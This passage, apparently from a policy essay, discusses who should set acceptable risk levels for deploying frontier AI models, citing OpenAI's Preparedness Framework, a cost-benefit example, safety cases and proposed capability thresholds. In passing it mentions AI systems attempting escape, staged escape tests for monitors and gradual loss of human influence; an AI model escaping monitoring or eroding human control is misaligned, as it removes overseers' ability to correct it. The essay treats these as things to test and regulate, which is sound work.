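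At present, developers mostly set their own limits. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys a model with high-risk capabilities. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders could call almost any level of risk "sufficiently minimized" if they were willing to defend it.

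Companies have a financial reason to set the acceptable level of risk too high. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model and lose $50 billion if the model caused a disaster. If it considered only its own money, it would release the model whenever the chance of disaster was below 20 percent. If the disaster would also cost everybody else $10 trillion, the release would be worth the risk only if that chance was below about 0.1 percent. Most of the people who would bear that cost have no say in the company's decision.

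The companies often agree that the decision isn't theirs. In a late 2026 proposal, OpenAI's leaders wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want shared capability thresholds, with each company showing that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross one, but they left open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. OpenAI's earlier call for international standards similarly sought shared definitions of good evidence, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports. Those standards would not automatically create licences or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. But for society to decide,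 some public body must be able to refuse.

It would be sensible for a legislature or regulator to set the acceptable risk, the developer to choose how to meet it and write the case, and independent reviewers to judge whether the case succeeds. Feakins and colleagues favour giving developers this flexibility, and object to turning safety cases into fixed technical rules. They also ask who decides which harms count. Clymer and colleagues consider catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Their safety case would therefore not cover a fault that harms many people slightly, or a gradual loss of human influence to which thousands of systems might each contribute a little while meeting their own limits.

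A regulator would also struggle to choose a usable number. The bank in the example can count attempts to get round a gate, but there are no past human extinctions to count. A legal limit of 1 in a million would probably lead companies to invent figures. The regulator could instead require something measurable, such as monitors that catch a given share of staged escape attempts. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the requirements for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a good place to start, because monitoring can be tested and becomes harder as models improve.

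The thresholds themselves are less promising. OpenAI would define them mainly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist says this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A company that could choose its own measure would have nearly as much freedom as one that chose its own limit, so the regulator needs tests it can run itself.
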